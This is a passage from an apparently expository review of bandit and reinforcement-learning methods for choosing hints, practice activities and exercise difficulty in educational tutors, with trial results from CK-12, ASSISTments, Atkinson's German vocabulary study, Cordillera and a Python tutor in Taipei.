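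For the protein question, the hint's lead in combined reward is 0.03, with a standard error of nearly 0.06. This is far from significant, so the rule would choose the paragraph. The designers give ability 60% of the weight, but on many questions the policy relies on second-attempt results because there is too little data to do anything else.

Where the data did show differences in ability, the choice of reward mattered more. For 178 biology questions of this kind, the researchers estimated how policies trained on different rewards would perform:

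| Policy | Second attempt right | Final ability |
|---|---|---|
| Random help | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Trained on second attempts | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Trained on ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| Trained on the combined reward | 63.7% | 0.332 |

The combined reward kept the whole gain in ability and recovered nearly half of the ability policy's loss on second attempts. The researchers and subject experts chose the 0.4 weight after looking at this trade-off. The trade-off is probably smaller than it looks here, since about 67 of the 1,336 biology questions would have passed the test for differences by chance. Across all 1,336, with the question-by-question rule in place, the policies trained for ability, second attempts and the combined reward performed almost the same, each with a second-attempt success rate of about 66% and a final ability of 0.10 to 0.11.

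These estimates came from old records, which is fairly simple when each decision stands alone and the original choices were random. The researchers learned a policy from 80% of the sessions, then looked in the remaining 20% at students who happened to have received the help it recommended. (The method gets much harder for long sequences of decisions.)

### The live comparison

In 2023 CK-12 tested the learned policy on new practice sessions, in biology in April and in the other courses in June and July. It randomly assigned each session to either the learned policy or randomly chosen help. The table lists the results for random help first.

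| Course | Sessions | Second attempt right | Final ability | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 62,464 | 58.5% → 68.3% | 0.87 → 1.01 | 67.6% → 71.2% |
| Chemistry | 43,364 | 54.7% → 59.2% | 0.99 → 1.08 | 58.1% → 60.4% |
| Physical science | 20,243 | 55.2% → 62.6% | 0.71 → 0.76 | 50.9% → 53.5% |
| Earth science | 19,116 | 59.3% → 65.8% | 0.57 → 0.72 | 44.1% → 47.6% |
| Life science | 13,486 | 55.9% → 64.2% | 0.93 → 1.13 | 60.8% → 65.1% |
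| Physics | 7,687 | 52.8% → 56.8% | 1.14 → 1.20 | 47.5% → 48.6% |

All 18 comparisons favour the learned policy. Three of the differences, on both longer-term measures in physics and on ability in physical science, are small enough to be due to chance. Physics had the fewest sessions and the fewest actions to choose from, about three per question compared with nearly six in biology. A bandit can't improve learning much on a question if all its hints are equally effective.

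The gains are large in second-attempt success but small in ability. Ability estimates vary a lot from session to session, and even the biggest improvement, in life science, is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But only first attempts count towards ability, so an increase means that students did better on other questions in the session. Second-attempt success is weaker evidence of learning, partly because some of the actions the policy favours remove a wrong option or reveal the answer's first letter.

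Random help is also a weak comparison, because it includes useless hints and sometimes no help at all, and a teacher would be unlikely to choose that way. The researchers used their old records to test one simple alternative, always showing the paragraph from the lesson. On the 1,175 biology questions that had a paragraph, the second-attempt success rate was 61.5% with this rule, against 67.3% with the learned policy. With random help, it was 55.1% on the slightly larger set of 1,336 questions. So a rule that needs no data might achieve around half of the improvement in second attempts.

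### When each hint reaches only a few students

An earlier trial on ASSISTments, an online platform used mostly for middle-school maths, was similar but had much less data per hint. *Automatic Interpretable Personalized Learning* (Prihar, Haim and colleagues, 2022) describes the two-month trial, in which students could ask for support on a problem. The system chose the support either at random or by Thompson sampling. The reward was 1 if the student got the next graded problem right at the first attempt.

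Students made about 50,000 requests under each method, and about 82% of them produced a usable reward. The success rate was 33.1% with random choice and 33.4% with Thompson sampling. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three.

The requests covered 2,923 problems, and the bandit showed each piece of support only 6.5 times on average. Even if one explanation raised success on the next problem from 30% to 40%, a big effect for a single explanation, detecting it reliably would take roughly 350 students per explanation. The reward also made things harder, because in CK-12's records the action that best helped students correct an answer was hardly more likely than the others to help with the next question.

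Prihar and colleagues add that students arrive in classes, which creates a problem specific to schools. Because the system updated its estimates only at night, a whole class could finish an evening assignment before the bandit learned from any of its students. An explanation that fits one teacher's method may also confuse another teacher's class, so what the bandit learns from one class can lead it to choose badly for the next.

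A second trial on the platform shows that even a large number of recommendations may not be enough. Prihar, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Skill-Related Videos on Online Learning*, collected 1,315 YouTube videos on 263 maths skills. A bandit chose to offer one of five videos or none. Across the experiment's two arms, students started problems about 560,000 times but asked for a video only about 0.7% of the time. The bandit received a reward whether or not the student watched a video, so nearly all of its data had nothing to do with the quality of the videos, and the bandit did no better than random choice.

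### Whether the best hint depends on the student

These policies give every student the same help for a given question, apart from the randomness in Thompson sampling. Schmucker and colleagues used data from 420,000 students to test whether struggling and strong students need different hints. They looked at 7,458 actions, along with 20 facts about each student or session, such as current ability, response time and the number of questions answered so far.

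Personalising hints helps only if the best hint differs between students. A hint can help some students more than others and still be the best choice for everyone. If a definition raises strong students' success by 20 points and weak students' by 5, and the alternative hint helps neither group, both groups should get the definition.

The effect on final ability did depend on how able the student already was for about 8% of actions, and on how far into the session the help came for about 10%. The researchers think the measure may be partly responsible, since a student near the end of a session has fewer questions left to change the ability estimate. For second-attempt success, no single fact about the student mattered for more than 1.1% of actions.

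Next they trained a model to choose, for each student, between the best action overall and one alternative. Among roughly 7,500 actions, they found only three alternatives for which the personalised choice was significantly better when they measured second attempts, and one when they measured ability. It was never significantly better on the combined reward or on session completion.

Schmucker and colleagues conclude that the differences between students were mostly too small to exploit, and that CK-12 would gain more from writing better hints than from training a more complicated policy. They caution that most of the questions test recall, and that help may need to be more individual when students are trying to understand something difficult. The 20 facts also leave out a lot about a student, such as whether she plans her own study or was paying attention, and the researchers didn't know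 whether students had read the help.

Sample size is again a problem. With 420 students in each of two groups, an experiment can reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points in second-attempt success. Choosing hints individually could easily raise success by two or three points without the experiment detecting it. The study is good evidence against large benefits from personalised hints in these courses, but it provides little evidence about small ones.

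MathBot, a chatbot that teaches arithmetic sequences, offers a smaller test with a different kind of choice. Cai, Grossman and colleagues (2021), in *Bandit algorithms to personalize educational chatbots*, first found that adults recruited online learned about as much from it as from Khan Academy's videos and written lessons. But some found it too slow and others too fast. The researchers therefore added a contextual bandit that decided, before each test question, whether to show an explanation and whether to add a practice problem. It knew the learner's pre-test score, and its reward for each lesson was

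150 × (1 if the answer was right) − seconds spent

In an experiment with over 400 people, learners whose lessons were adjusted by the bandit finished an average of 149 seconds (about 12%) sooner than learners whose lessons varied at random. The two groups scored about the same on the final quiz, and 9% of the bandit group dropped out, compared with 15% of the random group.

That is a benefit while the algorithm is learning, but personalisation may not have caused it. Cai and colleagues also fitted three policies to the data from the random group, to see which would work best afterwards. One used the pre-test score, another used eight facts about the learner, and the third chose the same action for everybody on a given question. The third did best, with an estimated reward of 55.0 per question against 46.3 for the bandit's own personalised policy, though the difference was not statistically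 significant.

Schmucker and colleagues cite a similar result for the volume tutor. A later analysis of data from 270 of its users estimated that a policy using pre-test scores and maths anxiety would do about as well as one that ignored them.

More encouraging evidence comes from a randomised experiment in ASSISTments, cited by Prihar and colleagues. Students with high prior knowledge learned more from a complete explanation, while those with low prior knowledge learned more from the same help in small pieces. A contextual bandit needs differences like this to improve on giving every student the same help. Prihar and colleagues also built a bandit that uses decision trees to group students and explanations, and simulated a year of its use by repeatedly sampling old records. It reached a success rate of 39.0%, against 35.5% for plain Thompson sampling and 33.8% for random choice. When every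 simulated day brought new students, it reached 35.6% and plain Thompson sampling 35.7%, so much of the first advantage may have come from seeing the same students again.

Schmucker and colleagues make a related criticism of this simulation and the one in *Getting too personal(ized)* (Li, Yee and colleagues, 2023). Both simulations suggest that personalisation can help in some settings, but both resample old records, which raises the risk of finding benefits that don't exist.

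The effects of help seem to vary more with human tutors. Vanacore, Groot and Thomas (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring*, analysed over 5,000 sessions in which middle-school students asked for live help with maths. The help raised success on the next problem by about 4 percentage points on average, and estimates for individual sessions ranged from −21 to +20. Students who had mastered less benefited more. Human tutors adapt what they say, well or badly, so these sessions differ far more than two readings of the same hint do. The study does not show that an algorithm could predict which sessions would go badly. Personalisation may help more with exercises, since the trial in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* found that personalising their difficulty raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations.

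### How adaptive assignment distorts later tests

CK-12 assigned help at random for months, which gave many students poor help but produced data that can be analyzed with ordinary statistics. A bandit that adapts during the experiment gives students better help, but its data are harder to interpret.

Suppose hints A and B each work half the time. By luck, the first three students who see A succeed and the first three who see B fail. Thompson sampling then has only about a 1 in 70 chance of showing B to the next student. A's success rate soon falls towards 50% as more students see it, but B's stays at zero until the algorithm tries it again. If the experiment ends before then, B looks worse than it is.

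Rafferty and colleagues used simulations to measure how much Thompson sampling reduces the chance of detecting a real difference. They simulated enough students for an ordinary experiment with equal groups to have an 80% chance. With Thompson sampling, the chance fell to 57% when outcomes were recorded as right or wrong and to 49% when they were scores on a continuous scale. Doubling the number of students raised these figures to 79% and 69%. Most of the loss comes from the uneven groups, because the algorithm gives the worse hint to too few students to measure it well.

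When the two options were equally good, a standard test found a difference 9.4% of the time instead of the expected 5%. When one option was worse, estimates of its success rate remained too low even with more data. In one set of simulations, the true rate was 35%, but the average estimate was still 28% after 11 times as many students as an ordinary experiment would need.

The order in which students arrive can make this much worse. If stronger students tend to start their homework later, a hint that leads early by luck will go to most of them, and they will raise its success rate. In the most extreme simulation of this kind, the test found a difference between two identical options 95% of the time. If stronger students come first, the test produces fewer false positives but also detects fewer real differences.

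Despite these drawbacks, Thompson sampling can give fewer students in the experiment the worse option. In simulations with 176 students and a moderate difference between two options, it gave the worse one to 15 students on average. Assigning the first half of the students at random and then giving the rest the option that looked better, much as CK-12 did, gave the worse one to 45. A more cautious version, which chose the better-looking option only if the difference was significant and otherwise picked arbitrarily, gave it to 52.

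Later work with real educational data found much the same problem. *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (2021) draws on three university classes and reports that Thompson sampling can increase the rates of both false positives and missed differences up to twofold. In *Adversarial bandits for drawing generalizable conclusions in non-adversarial experiments* (2022), Yang, Zhang and Rafferty resampled results from 22 ASSISTments experiments. In the seven with the largest effects, the chance of detecting the difference was 62% with equal random assignment and 40% with Thompson sampling. When they pooled the outcomes to make the two options identical, the false positive rate was 5.1% with random assignment and 8.7% with Thompson sampling.

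Researchers have proposed several compromises. Yang and colleagues tried *adversarial* bandits, which explore more because they don't assume that an option's success rate stays fixed. Two of these had a 61% chance of detecting the difference, with no increase in false positives, but they gave students only 12% and 19% of Thompson sampling's improvement over random assignment. *Algorithms for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (2021) proposes mixing Thompson sampling with random assignment, so that neither option runs short of data. *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education* (2023) describes a burn-in period, in which the first students get a random option before the bandit takes over. With the two equal hints, that would give B more than three students before the algorithm could drop it. Rafferty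 and colleagues found that optimistic starting values, like those in AXIS, also help, because they make the algorithm try every option more often early on.

How much this matters depends on how people use the results. If a tutor only has to choose between two hints, a bad estimate for the dropped hint does little harm as long as the other is at least as good. But CK-12's writers also use the estimates to decide which hints to rewrite, and if three students happen to do badly after seeing a good hint, the writers could end up rewriting it. Schmucker and colleagues still plan to move to adaptive assignment because the courses keep gaining new questions and hints, and they list the higher rate of false findings as a problem they will have to address.

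## Planning a sequence of lessons and exercises

A bandit scores each hint by its immediate result, so it misses cases where one piece of teaching makes a later one more effective. Suppose a student has two short slots left before a test, and the tutor can fill each with an explanation or an exercise. An exercise alone raises her expected score by 5 points and an explanation alone by 2, but an exercise that follows the explanation raises it by 20. A bandit rewarded for the immediate gain in each slot will assign two exercises, for a total of 10 points, even though the explanation followed by the exercise would raise her score by 22.

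Reinforcement learning can find the better order because it credits each action with what the action makes possible later. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = E[r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* the state that follows and *a′* any action available there. For the first slot, the explanation has a value of 2 + 20 = 22 and the exercise a value of 5 + 5 = 10.

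Estimating these values from real students is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. Researchers have simplified the problem by assuming a theory of learning, describing students with only a few facts, or rewarding the tutor at every step instead of waiting for the test. These shortcuts make it hard to tell how much of a tutor's success comes from planning ahead.

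### Temporary and permanent learning

Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, wanted students to remember German nouns a week after a single lesson. In his model, each word is unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned for a given student. The student always translates temporarily and permanently learned words correctly, and never translates unlearned words correctly.

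Studying an unlearned word can make it temporarily or permanently learned, and studying a temporarily learned word can make it permanent. A temporarily learned word may slip back to unlearned whenever the student gets another word wrong. Atkinson assumed that every word still in the temporary state at the end of the lesson would be forgotten within the week, so the goal was to get as many words as possible into the permanent state.

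Finding the ideal policy would require comparing every possible course of the lesson. With 336 trials and 12 words to choose from on each, there are more than 10³⁶² sequences, even before counting the student's possible answers. Atkinson instead used a one-step rule that picks the word most likely to become permanently learned on the current trial. Simulations had suggested that such a rule comes close to the best policy for a variety of similar models.

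To illustrate the rule with made-up probabilities, suppose that studying a new word has a 10% chance of teaching it permanently and a 50% chance of teaching it temporarily. Studying a temporarily learned word has a 40% chance of making the learning permanent, and each error on another word has a 20% chance of making the student forget it.

A student studies *Löffel* (spoon), makes ten errors on other words, and then translates *Löffel* correctly. She also studies *Gabel* (fork) and translates it correctly on the very next trial. The right answer for *Löffel* is better evidence of permanent learning, because a temporary memory would have had only a 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 chance of surviving ten errors. The chances that she has learned the words permanently are

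*Löffel*: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.11) = 0.65

*Gabel*: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17

Every trial ends by showing the correct translation, which gives a temporarily learned word another 40% chance of becoming permanent. That raises the two figures to 0.79 and 0.50. The tutor must now choose which word to show again.

| | *Löffel* | *Gabel* |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer now | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the word is already permanent | 0.79 | 0.50 |
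| Increase in that chance from one more trial | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The one-step rule picks *Gabel*. Rewarding the tutor for the next right answer would not favor either word, since the student would get both right. A test at the end of the lesson has the same weakness, because the student would also get temporarily learned words right.

The one-step rule's choice is based only on the word it is about to show. Showing a student an unlearned word will produce an error, which may make her forget words she has learned only temporarily. A policy that planned the whole lesson would take that forgetting into account.

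### The test a week later

Atkinson tried the rule on 120 Stanford undergraduates who knew no German. The lesson lasted about two hours and covered 84 nouns, in seven lists of 12. On each trial, each student saw one of the lists, typed a translation of one word on it, and then saw the right answer. Atkinson randomly assigned 30 students to each of four ways of choosing the word.

One group got the words in random order, and another chose their own, with advice to practise words they didn't know. A computer chose words for the other two groups using the one-step rule. For one group, it treated all the words as equally difficult, which required only five numbers, estimated from an earlier pilot study. For the other, it used five numbers for each word, or 420 in all.

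| How the lesson chose words | Accuracy during practice | Right a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Highest | 38% |
| One-step rule, equal difficulty | Second | 54% |
| Student's own choice | Third | 58% |
| One-step rule, separate difficulties | Lowest | 79% |

The groups' ranking during practice was the exact reverse of their ranking a week later. The more successful methods spent more trials on words the student didn't know, which produced more wrong answers, so the reversal doesn't mean that mistakes themselves helped students learn. A bandit choosing among the four methods by practice accuracy would have settled on random order, the worst of them.

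Atkinson included random order only as a benchmark and didn't expect it to work well, so the students who chose for themselves are a fairer comparison. The best method beat them by 21 percentage points. The one-step rule had no such advantage when it treated all words as equally difficult. Both versions of the rule had the same goal and looked equally far ahead, so the computer's advantage over the students came from good information about each word.

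The subject was also unusually easy to model. Atkinson treated the words as unrelated apart from the errors they caused, and assumed that all students learned at the same rate. Neither assumption would hold in a physics course, where one idea depends on another.

### When to tell and when to ask

Cordillera is a physics tutor that discusses problems with students in ordinary language. At many steps, it can either tell the student what comes next or ask her for it. At some steps, it can also ask her to justify her answer or move on. Every student gets the same problems and steps, so the policy controls only how much of the reasoning the student has to do.

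A question makes the student think, but it can waste time if she already knows the answer or has no idea, so it isn't obvious that asking is better than telling. Chi, VanLehn and Litman (2010) point out in *The More the Merrier?* that more interaction does not always produce more learning. According to the abstract of *An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural language tutoring system*, there had been little evidence that a tutor's decisions affect learning when the content stays the same.

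Chi (2009), in *Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter*, tested this by learning policies from data. Cordillera first taught students while making its decisions at random. Chi then used the records to estimate how likely each action was to lead from one state to another, and what learning gain followed at the end. (Later researchers tried to infer rewards for the individual decisions from that one final result.)

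An algorithm called *policy iteration* can use these estimates to compute a policy. It starts from any policy and calculates the expected total reward from every state. It then switches to a different action wherever that would do better, and repeats both steps until no switch helps. The result is the best policy for the estimated model, but it may not be the best for students if the estimates are poor.

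The small dataset made poor estimates a serious risk. Chi considered 50 facts about the student and the conversation, including past performance and how much of the work the student had been doing. Even if each fact had only two values, there would be about 10¹⁵ states, and nearly all of them would be missing from the data. Chi therefore tried 11 methods of picking a few useful facts, and trained separate policies for different physics principles.

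An earlier policy, DichGain, had failed to produce more learning overall than random decisions. Its reward split students into high and low gain groups and treated everyone in each group alike. If the cutoff is a gain of 0.50, a student who gains 0.51 counts the same as one who gains 0.95, and as the opposite of one who gains 0.49. With so few students, discarding that much information is a serious loss.

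The next policy, NormGain, used the normalised learning gain as the reward. But Chi also changed the training data and the method for choosing facts about the student, so the improvement may not be due to the new reward. To test whether the decisions mattered, Chi trained an opposite policy, InvNormGain, to favour decisions that contributed little or nothing to learning. Students taught with NormGain learned more than those taught with InvNormGain.

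So the choice between telling and asking can affect learning even when the content is identical. But outperforming a policy designed to teach badly is weak evidence that the NormGain policy teaches well. NormGain students also did better than earlier students who received random decisions, though the two groups came from separate studies and Chi had not randomly assigned students to them. In a later comparison, Cordillera with learned policies outperformed Andes, the physics tutor with coloured feedback, but the two tutors differ in much more than their policies.

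### Paying for each activity

Chi's method fits a model of how students change and then plans with it. A *model-free* method, like the volume tutor's, adjusts the policy directly without such a model. This avoids modeling errors, but it usually needs data from more students.

Bassen and colleagues used such a method in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*. Their linear algebra course for Amazon employees taught three skills, each with a video, a written explanation, a worked example and a practice question. The scheduler could assign any of these 12 activities that the learner had not yet seen, or end the course with a post-test. It based each choice on 30 facts: the learner's results on six pre-test questions, which activities she had completed, and her score on each. For the videos and other explanations, the score recorded whether she said she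 had fully understood.

The scheduler received one point for each activity it assigned. After the post-test, which had the same six questions as the pre-test, it received a final reward of

1 + Σ max(0, post − pre) − (1 + ψ) × H

where *H* is the number of activities and ψ the penalty for each, set at 0.2. Adding the points from along the way gives a total of

R = 1 + Σ max(0, post − pre) − 0.2 × H

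The scheduler gains points when it assigns activities and loses the same number later. Bassen and colleagues included these temporary points because, in tests with simulated learners, they encouraged the scheduler to try longer and more varied courses. Without them, a scheduler that hasn't yet found any useful activities may learn to send everyone straight to the test.

Suppose a learner goes from two right answers to five. If she needed five activities, the total reward is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If she completed all 12, it is 1 + 3 − 2.4 = 1.6. Each activity subtracts 0.2 from the reward, so it is worth assigning only if it adds at least 0.2 right answers on average, for example by helping one learner in five answer one more question.

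Of the 1,987 people who enrolled, 1,830 used the scheduler, 91 followed a fixed sequence of all 12 activities, and 66 chose their own. As training went on, the average number of activities the scheduler assigned fell from about ten to about four. The last 200 learners were most likely to see two particular videos, a practice question and a worked example. The scheduler assigned learners 0.6 fewer activities for each extra right answer on the pre-test.

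Training may explain little of the scheduler's advantage in test gains over the fixed sequence. Its learners' gains stayed about level throughout the experiment, even early on, when it had hardly any training. If training had taught it to produce larger gains, later learners should have gained more than the first ones. Its clearer achievement was learning to leave out more than half of the activities it had been assigning without reducing the gains.

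The comparison with learners who chose for themselves is also uncertain because more of those learners dropped out, and the less motivated ones may have left first. Learners took the same short test both times, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could use linear algebra elsewhere.

### Tracking a student through a Python course

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* returns to Atkinson's approach of planning with an explicit model of learning. Its tutor chooses among four difficulty levels, from easy to very hard, for Python exercises given to high-school students in Taipei. Students can resubmit answers without limit but must solve each problem before moving on, so nearly all of them eventually succeed. Few succeed on the first try. Whether an answer is right is therefore weak evidence of what the student knows.

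The algorithm uses a measure of how much work an answer took. An LLM compares each version of the student's code with the previous one and counts only changes to the logic or approach, not corrected typos or formatting. This count explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, while the raw number of submissions explained 8%.

Chung and colleagues describe the student's knowledge by the number of meaningful attempts she would need on a standard problem, *SE*. A lower number means greater skill. She starts a module at *c*₁ + *c*₂ and moves towards *c*₂, the lowest number she could reach with unlimited practice. If *a* is the difficulty of a problem, from 0 to 3, then after solving it her new level is

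SE′ = c₂ + (SE − c₂) × e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

where τ is her learning speed. Suppose *c*₁ is 4, *c*₂ is 1 and τ is 0.2, so she starts out needing five attempts. An easy problem lowers this to 4.1, and a very hard one to 2.7. The formula simply assumes that harder problems teach more, as long as the student solves them, and that she never forgets.

The tutor can't see *c*₁, *c*₂ or τ, so it uses a *particle filter*, a list of possible students called particles. Each particle has its own values of *c*₁, *c*₂ and τ and a weight for how plausible it is. After every problem, particles that predicted the observed number of attempts well gain weight, and the others lose it.

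For example, suppose a fast learner with τ = 0.5 and a slow one with τ = 0.1 start with equal weight, and both have *c*₁ = 4 and *c*₂ = 1. The model predicts that a medium problem will take the fast learner 4.2 meaningful attempts on average and the slow learner 7.6. If the real student needs four, the fast learner's weight rises from 50% to 73%. The tutor's particles come from the records of earlier students.

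Chat messages help set the weights at the start of each module. An LLM scores the student's conversations with the tutoring chatbot, rating questions about a concept higher than requests for the answer. A prediction model combines this score with the student's coding history and other data to estimate whether she is a fast or slow learner. In pilot data, adding the LLM's measures raised the model's chance of ranking a random fast learner above a random slow one from 64% to 72%.

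### Planning ten problems ahead

The obvious reward would be an increase in estimated mastery, but Chung and colleagues wanted to keep students engaged as well. They reward the algorithm for matching the difficulty of a problem to the student's estimated level. The level depends on how much of the initial gap remains,

(SE − c₂) / c₁

If more than 60% of the gap remains, the right difficulty is easy. It becomes medium at 60%, hard at 40% and very hard at 20%. A perfect match earns 1 point, and each level of mismatch subtracts 0.25. The researchers chose these thresholds by hand, using pilot data and teaching expertise. The algorithm therefore optimizes for mastery only indirectly, through a model's estimate of it and a schedule written by people. The reward doesn't use exam scores, so the exam is a useful independent check.

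To choose the next problem, the algorithm tries out each of the four difficulties in simulation:

1. It picks a particle at random according to the weights and treats it as the real student.
2. It simulates that student solving a problem of the chosen difficulty, followed by nine more problems with difficulties chosen by a simpler rule.
3. It adds up the rewards, repeats the simulation 50 times and takes the average.

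The tutor then assigns a problem of the difficulty with the highest average. After the student solves it, the algorithm updates the weights and makes a new plan instead of following the rest of the old one. Engineers call this *model predictive control*.

Before the trial, the researchers compared this method with others on simulated students based on their pilot data. A perfect score is 1 point per problem.

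| How the tutor chose difficulty | Average reward per problem |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 0.58 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.67 |
| Particle filter, one problem ahead | 0.93 |
| Particle filter, ten problems ahead | 0.94 |
| Ten problems ahead, with the student's true numbers | 0.98 |

Looking ten problems ahead was barely better than looking one ahead. This makes sense because the reward comes after every problem and the student's level improves whatever the tutor assigns. As with Atkinson's vocabulary lesson, good estimates seem to matter more than long plans. But the simulated students follow the algorithm's model exactly, so these scores measure how well each method maximizes the reward, not how much real students learn.

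When the researchers used the reward to train a model-free policy for comparison, the policy learned to assign the hardest problems every time, so they had to add a larger penalty for starting with difficult problems.

### The trial in Taipei

The trial ran for five months in ten high schools, as part of a course with an official certificate. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned each student to the adaptive algorithm or to a fixed sequence that went from easy to hard within each module. Both groups had the same lectures, problem bank and chatbot, and everyone had to complete some medium, hard and very hard problems. Students took the final exam on paper, without digital devices, and outside graders marked it.

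Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those who used the adaptive algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those who did not, after adjustment for differences in background. An effect of this size would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 56th. Before adjustment, the average mark was 35.5 with the algorithm and 31.8 without it. The researchers equate the effect with six to nine months of schooling, but this conversion relies on general estimates of how much students learn in a year, which may not apply to a Python course.

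The course enrolled 1,047 students. The analysis leaves out 94 who didn't take the exam, 29 flagged for cheating and 154 in their final year. The final-year students followed a faster course, and technical delays meant that the algorithm was active for only about half of it. That is a sensible reason to leave them out, but when the final-year students are included, the effect is about 0.115 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. Students in the two groups were about equally likely to be left out, so a difference in dropout probably doesn't explain the effect.

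Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008), though the difference between the two groups in Taipei narrowly missed statistical significance. Ruan and Nie found a similar pattern with the volume tutor, which helped the weakest children most. A fixed sequence may move too fast for some beginners and too slowly for others, while students with experience can cope with either.

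The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive algorithm spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. The researchers used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. The estimated effect through time was about 0.19 standard deviations and through attempts about 0.15, enough to account for the whole improvement. They concluded that the algorithm worked mainly by keeping students engaged.

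This conclusion is less secure than the exam result because the researchers randomly assigned the algorithm but not how long students worked. More motivated students may work longer and score higher, and the analysis can adjust only for differences the researchers measured. They calculated that the estimated effect through engagement would disappear if unmeasured factors created a correlation of about 0.3 between engagement and exam scores.

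Time and attempts are also ambiguous measures of engagement. The adaptive algorithm assigned harder problems on average, which take longer and need more attempts even if the student is no more interested. For students of the same skill, the tutor's model predicts four times as many attempts on a very hard problem as on an easy one.

The researchers tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation using pilot data from students who had received problems of random difficulty. They found no significant link between average difficulty and exam scores, but the analysis included only 28 students, and the estimate was positive and very imprecise. Harder practice could therefore still explain part of the gain. A comparison group with a fixed sequence of equally hard problems would show how much of the gain came from adapting the difficulty to each student.

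## Linking a late test result to earlier teaching decisions

The Python tutor in Taipei received a reward after every problem, while Chi's physics policies received only one, the learning gain at the end. A final test is closer to what a school cares about, but the algorithm then has to work out which of its many earlier decisions caused the result, which is called the *credit assignment* problem.

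Suppose a tutor makes forty decisions in a lesson, each time either telling the student the next step or asking her for it. The student then scores 70% on the post-test. Perhaps six of the questions taught her something, four of the explanations bored her, and the other thirty decisions made no difference. The records contain the forty decisions and the score, but not which decisions affected it. If she had slept badly and scored 55%, the same forty decisions would look worse.

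The algorithm can separate the decisions only by comparing many students. Say the tutor chooses at random, and asking at one particular point raises the post-test score by one point out of 100. Among students who got the same choice, scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. By the formula used earlier for CK-12's hints, detecting the difference takes

2 × 2.8² × 15² / 1² ≈ 3,500 students per option

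If a short quiz right after the decision showed the same one-point difference with a standard deviation of 5, about 390 students per option would be enough. The post-test is noisier because it also depends on the other 39 decisions and on everything else the student knows.

Late rewards also slow the computation. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates the action values described earlier by repeated updates. If every reward before the post-test is zero, the first useful update changes only the value of the last decision. The next can change the value of the decision before it, and so on back through the lesson. Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, using a simple game in which a program crosses a grid, collecting points and avoiding penalties. Q-learning solved the game when the program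 received its points immediately, but did no better than random moves when the program received only the total at the end.

### Dividing the score among the decisions

One remedy is to estimate how much each decision contributed to the final result, then train on the estimates as if they were immediate rewards. Azizsoltani, Kim and colleagues (2019) do this in *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* by assuming that the contributions add up to the final result, apart from random noise. Suppose one student gets two questions and one explanation and gains 7 points, while another gets one question and two explanations and gains 5. If all questions have the same effect, and so do all explanations, a question is worth 3 points and an explanation 1.

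In a real lesson the effect of a question depends on the situation. The researchers therefore use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar situations are likely to have similar effects. Before looking at the results, they give the contributions *r* an expected value μ and a matrix *C* that sets how closely any two contributions should agree. If *R* is the list of final results, *D* a matrix that adds up each student's contributions, σ² the variance of the noise and *I* the identity matrix, the estimate is

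E[r | R] = μ + C Dᵀ (D C Dᵀ + σ² I)⁻¹ (R − D μ)

The last bracket is the gap between the actual and expected results, and the rest of the formula divides this gap among the decisions. A decision gets a larger share if its effect was more uncertain to begin with, or if similar decisions with other students also came before surprising results.

This works only if the tutor has varied its decisions. If an explanation always comes before a certain exercise, more data cannot separate their effects. Azizsoltani and colleagues saw this in their grid game, where some error remained because certain positions allowed only one move. The computing time also grows with the cube of the number of students, so twice as many students take eight times as long.

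InferNet replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network *f*, which predicts a reward from each state and action. Training adjusts the network to minimise

(R − Σ f(sₜ, aₜ))²

so that the predicted rewards for a lesson add up to its final result. The computing time grows only in proportion to the data, and the network can keep learning as new data arrive. In 40 Atari video games, programs trained on InferNet's rewards beat those trained on delayed rewards in 32. They did at least as well as programs with the true immediate rewards in only eight. In the grid game, InferNet needed about 150 recorded games to find the best route, against about ten with the true rewards.

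In these games, the contributions add up to the final reward because the researchers created that reward by summing the points they had hidden. In learning, the value of one step can depend on an earlier one. In the earlier example with two slots before a test, an exercise was worth 5 points on its own and 20 after an explanation. InferNet can represent this only if the state includes whether the student has seen the explanation, because the network has no memory of earlier steps. Neither method adds new information about the student, so if she was unlucky on the post-test, both divide the points she lost among the decisions.

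### Inferred rewards in university courses

Min Chi's group at North Carolina State University has tried such methods in Deep Thought, a logic tutor for a university course in discrete mathematics. For each problem, the tutor decides whether the student should solve it or study a worked example, making about 19 decisions per student. In *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction*, Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2019) used the records of 786 students to train one policy on delayed rewards and another on rewards inferred by the Gaussian process. The reward was the improvement in a student's score per minute of study.

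In spring 2018, 33 students finished the work with the delayed-reward policy and 41 with random decisions, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. That autumn, 41 students finished with the inferred-reward policy and 43 with random decisions, again with no significant difference overall. But among students who had been more efficient on the pre-test, those with the inferred-reward policy had higher efficiency afterwards than those with random decisions (2.92 against −0.72). The less efficient half did about equally well either way.

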